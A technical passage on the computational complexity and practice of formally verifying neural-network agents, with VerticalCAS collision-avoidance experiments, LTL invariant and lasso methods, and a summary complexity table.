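Verifying bounded CTL properties in general is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME. The upper bound comes from the exponential size of the MILP. The lower bound uses the same kind of quantified logic formula as the PSPACE-hardness proof for quantized networks. At each step, the agent selects the next variable and the environment sets it to 0 or 1, which gives two successors. The CTL formula has an A for each "for every" and an E for each "there is". Once every variable has a value, the network evaluates the logic formula, using components like those in the 3SAT reduction.

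Akintunde and colleagues prove the same two bounds for several agents and a bounded version of ATL. With K agents and an environment, each with b moves, a state can have bᴷ⁺¹ successors. For a coalition trying to reach a state, the translation joins the coalition's moves with "or" as alternatives, and the program must cover all the opponents' moves.

They leave open whether a violation always has an initial state with polynomially many digits. If it does, bounded ATL is PSPACE-complete, and bounded safety for several agents is coNP-complete.

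The argument that bounds the certificate for a single network suggests that the answer is yes. If we fix the agents' moves and the activation patterns along every branch of a violation, each branch imposes linear inequalities on the initial state alone, with coefficients of polynomial length. There may be exponentially many inequalities, but a corner of the region they define solves a system of only as many equations as the initial state has coordinates. So if any initial state violates the property, one with polynomially many digits should too. A program could try these states one at a time and explore the branches in turn, using polynomial memory. This is only a sketch, and a full proof would have to handle strict inequalities and integer variables.

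All these bounds assume k is written in unary, as if the formula had one operator per step. With k in binary, even safety for one agent is coNEXPTIME-hard, because the repeated network is a special case in which the agent's action becomes the next state.

### One aircraft with a neural advisory system

VerticalCAS is a prototype collision avoidance system that gives a pilot one of nine advisories every second. The advisories are "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend", and six instructions to climb or descend at some minimum rate. The system is meant to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

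In the single-agent version, only one aircraft has the system, and the other flies level. The system has one network for each previous advisory, and each network has five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. If the current climb rate already complies with the new advisory, the pilot keeps that rate. Otherwise the pilot picks one of three accelerations, for example g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The proofs do not cover the values in between, which a real pilot could choose.

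The tests start with one aircraft descending toward the other at between 19.5 and 43.5 feet per second. At 19.5 feet per second, the vertical distance between them stays above 100 feet at each of the first ten seconds, whatever the pilot chooses. At higher rates, the descending aircraft can come too close for a few seconds before it recovers.

VENMAS found such a violation for an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second. Every second, the network advises a climb, and the pilot accelerates upward at g/4, about 8 feet per second squared. The equations of motion give the whole sequence.

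| Time | Other aircraft's relative altitude | Climb rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −129.0 feet | −22.5 feet per second |
| 1 second | −110.5 feet | −14.5 feet per second |
| 2 seconds | −100.1 feet | −6.4 feet per second |
| 3 seconds | −97.7 feet | 1.7 feet per second |

The aircraft is 2.3 feet too close at the third second. If the pilot keeps accelerating, the distance is 103 feet one second later. At the time of the violation, the two aircraft are still 22 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so this is not a near mid-air collision. The property is a stricter requirement that depends only on altitude.

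For this system, solving the single large MILP was usually faster than solving many small ones, because the bounds on altitude and climb rate stayed tight for ten steps.

### Two aircraft with their own advisory systems

Akintunde and colleagues then gave both aircraft a VerticalCAS. They call them the ownship and the intruder. Six variables describe the state.

| Variable | Range |
|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, h | −3,000 to 3,000 feet |
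| Ownship's climb rate | −2,500 to 2,500 |
| Intruder's climb rate | −2,500 to 2,500 |
| Time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation | 0 to 40 seconds |
| Last advisory to the ownship | 1 to 9 |
| Last advisory to the intruder | 1 to 9 |

Each aircraft has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. A network receives the first four variables, has seven hidden layers of 45 ReLUs each, and outputs a score for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the highest score. Even if both previous advisories are known, one second of flight involves two networks with 630 ReLUs in total.

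Each pilot has up to two accelerations to choose from at every step. If these are aₒ for the ownship and aᵢ for the intruder, and the climb rates are vₒ and vᵢ, then one second later

new h = h − (vₒ − vᵢ) − ½(aₒ − aᵢ).

The climb rates change by aₒ and aᵢ, and the remaining time decreases by one second. With two pilots, a state has up to four successors, so there can be 4⁵ = 1,024 different futures after five seconds.

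A state counts as safe if the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically. The experiments check two ATL properties:

- the ownship has a strategy that makes the state safe after k steps, whatever the intruder does;
- the intruder has no strategy that prevents the state from being safe after k steps.

The first property implies the second. The second can hold without the first because it lets the ownship choose its acceleration in response to the intruder's, while the first requires the ownship to choose without knowing the intruder's acceleration.

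Akintunde and colleagues allow a strategy to use different accelerations in states that look the same to the pilot, who knows only a climb rate and the last advisory. If the first property holds, a suitable acceleration exists in every relevant state, but the pilot might not be able to tell which one it is.

All tests start with the ownship descending at 5 feet per second, the intruder climbing at 5 feet per second, 25 seconds until they lose horizontal separation, and "clear of conflict" as the last advisory to both. Only the relative altitude varies, within 2 feet of −30, 10, 50 or 90 feet. At −30 feet, the aircraft are moving toward each other. In the other three cases, the ownship starts below the intruder, so they are moving apart.

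The table shows how long the single large MILP took to settle the first property, in seconds. The time limit was one hour.

| Steps | From −30 feet | From 10 feet | From 50 feet | From 90 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Timeout | Timeout | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | Timeout | Timeout | 9.6 | 9.2 |

Some of the answers follow from the equations of motion. No acceleration in the model exceeds 11.7 feet per second squared, so h can increase by at most 21.7 feet in one second and 66.8 feet in two. So the aircraft cannot be 100 feet apart after one second if h starts near −30, 10 or 50 feet, or after two seconds if h starts near −30 or 10. Both properties therefore fail in these cases, whatever the networks advise.

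With a separate MILP for each sequence of choices, VENMAS never finished four steps, but from −30 feet it settled three steps in 59 seconds on one processor, while the single program took 303 seconds. Akintunde and colleagues suggest that separate programs do better when a violation exists, because the search ends at the first program with a solution. When there is no violation, they expect ruling out one program with tight bounds to be faster than ruling out many small ones. The results only partly fit this explanation. From 10 feet, only the single program settled the first property for three steps.

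The method can check about five seconds ahead in the easier encounters and three in the harder ones. The set of initial states is also narrow, since only one variable ranges over an interval. A verifier for a certified system would have to cover thousands of feet and dozens of seconds.

### Properties without a time limit

Undecidability rules out a program that always answers correctly, but a program may still settle many cases and report "unknown" otherwise. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) takes this approach for agents that remember past observations, such as those controlled by recurrent networks. It uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express basic properties such as "always safe" and "eventually at the goal". An LTL formula describes a single future, and the agent must satisfy it in every possible future.

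They combine three techniques, all of which already work on the frozen lake.

- A bounded search examines every future up to some depth. If all of them reach the goal by then, "eventually" holds. If one becomes unsafe, "always" fails.
- A lasso is a future that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. The system can repeat the loop forever, so "eventually" fails. The walker who slips against the edge and stays on tile 1 is an example.
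- An invariant is a set that contains all initial states and that the system can never leave. If all its states are safe, "always safe" holds. The seven tiles without holes form an invariant.

The tool searches for invariants in two ways. It can start from the initial states and add successors until no new states appear, or start from all states and repeatedly replace the set with its successors until only safe states remain. The second method also checks the first few steps from the initial states separately. With real-valued states, either search can run forever, so the tool stops at a maximum depth.

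It first tries interval and linear bounds, which are fast, and then an exact MILP. The fast bounds can help prove an invariant, but they cannot establish a lasso, because the system might never reach the states that two overlapping boxes share.

Hosseini and colleagues credit Hosseini and Lomuscio's 2023 algorithm with introducing invariants to verify safety without a time limit. That algorithm handled one agent with a recurrent network, while the 2025 version allows several agents and any LTL formula.

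In one test, a network must balance a pole on a moving cart, keeping the cart within one unit of the center and the pole's angle below one of four limits between 4.5 and 18 degrees. The tool proved that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units does this forever, taking 5 to 12 seconds for each limit. A network with one layer of 16 units violates all four limits. For a single layer of 32 units, the tool found an invariant for the strictest limit in 41 seconds but ran out of time on two looser ones, even though the same invariant also proves those.

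These proofs assume that the pole starts upright at the center of the track. They also use an approximation of the cart's motion, because the original equations contain trigonometric functions and the method works only with piecewise linear ones. A guarantee for the original equations would have to account for the approximation error.

Properties that use "eventually" were harder to check. The agent's task was to swing a pendulum up close to the vertical, and the search went up to 20 steps deep. For a network with two recurrent layers of 10 units, the tool exceeded its 10,000-second limit on three of four versions of the property.

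Hosseini and colleagues also compared methods for verifying bounded properties on a simulated moon lander, checking whether its tilt is less than 6 degrees after a given number of steps. An older method by Akintunde and colleagues took 8,649 seconds for five steps and timed out at six. For ten steps, the 2023 method took 1,392 seconds and the new one took 396. The 2025 paper describes the new method as about ten times faster than the 2023 one, but at ten steps it was 3.5 to 4 times faster for all three tilt limits. In another test, with two and four agents, running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

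### Finite and neural systems compared

A network's weights are a succinct description, so it is natural to compare a neural agent with a succinct finite model. Real-valued states do not seem to make verification much harder when the number of steps is limited. Bounded CTL for a neural agent is PSPACE-hard, and CTL on succinct finite models is PSPACE-complete even without a step limit.

Even with no limit on the number of steps, a model checker can cover all futures of a finite system, because the system must eventually repeat a state. A neural agent with exact real numbers may never repeat a state, and no program can decide reachability for all such agents. The table lists the published results, where "bounded" means that the limit on the number of steps is written in unary (as tally marks).

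| System | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit finite model | CTL, or ATL with perfect information | Polynomial time |
| Succinct finite model | CTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Succinct finite model | ATL with perfect information | EXPTIME-complete |
| One ReLU network, run once | Is every output permitted? | coNP-complete |
| Width-4 network, run repeatedly | Can it reach the target within T rounds, with T in tally marks? | NP-complete |
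| Width-4 network, run repeatedly | The same, with T in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Width-4 network, run repeatedly | Can it ever reach the target? | Undecidable |
| One neural agent | Bounded safety | coNP-complete |
| One neural agent | Bounded CTL | PSPACE-hard, in coNEXPTIME |
| Several neural agents | Bounded ATL | PSPACE-hard, in coNEXPTIME |
| One or more neural agents | CTL or LTL without a step limit | Undecidable |
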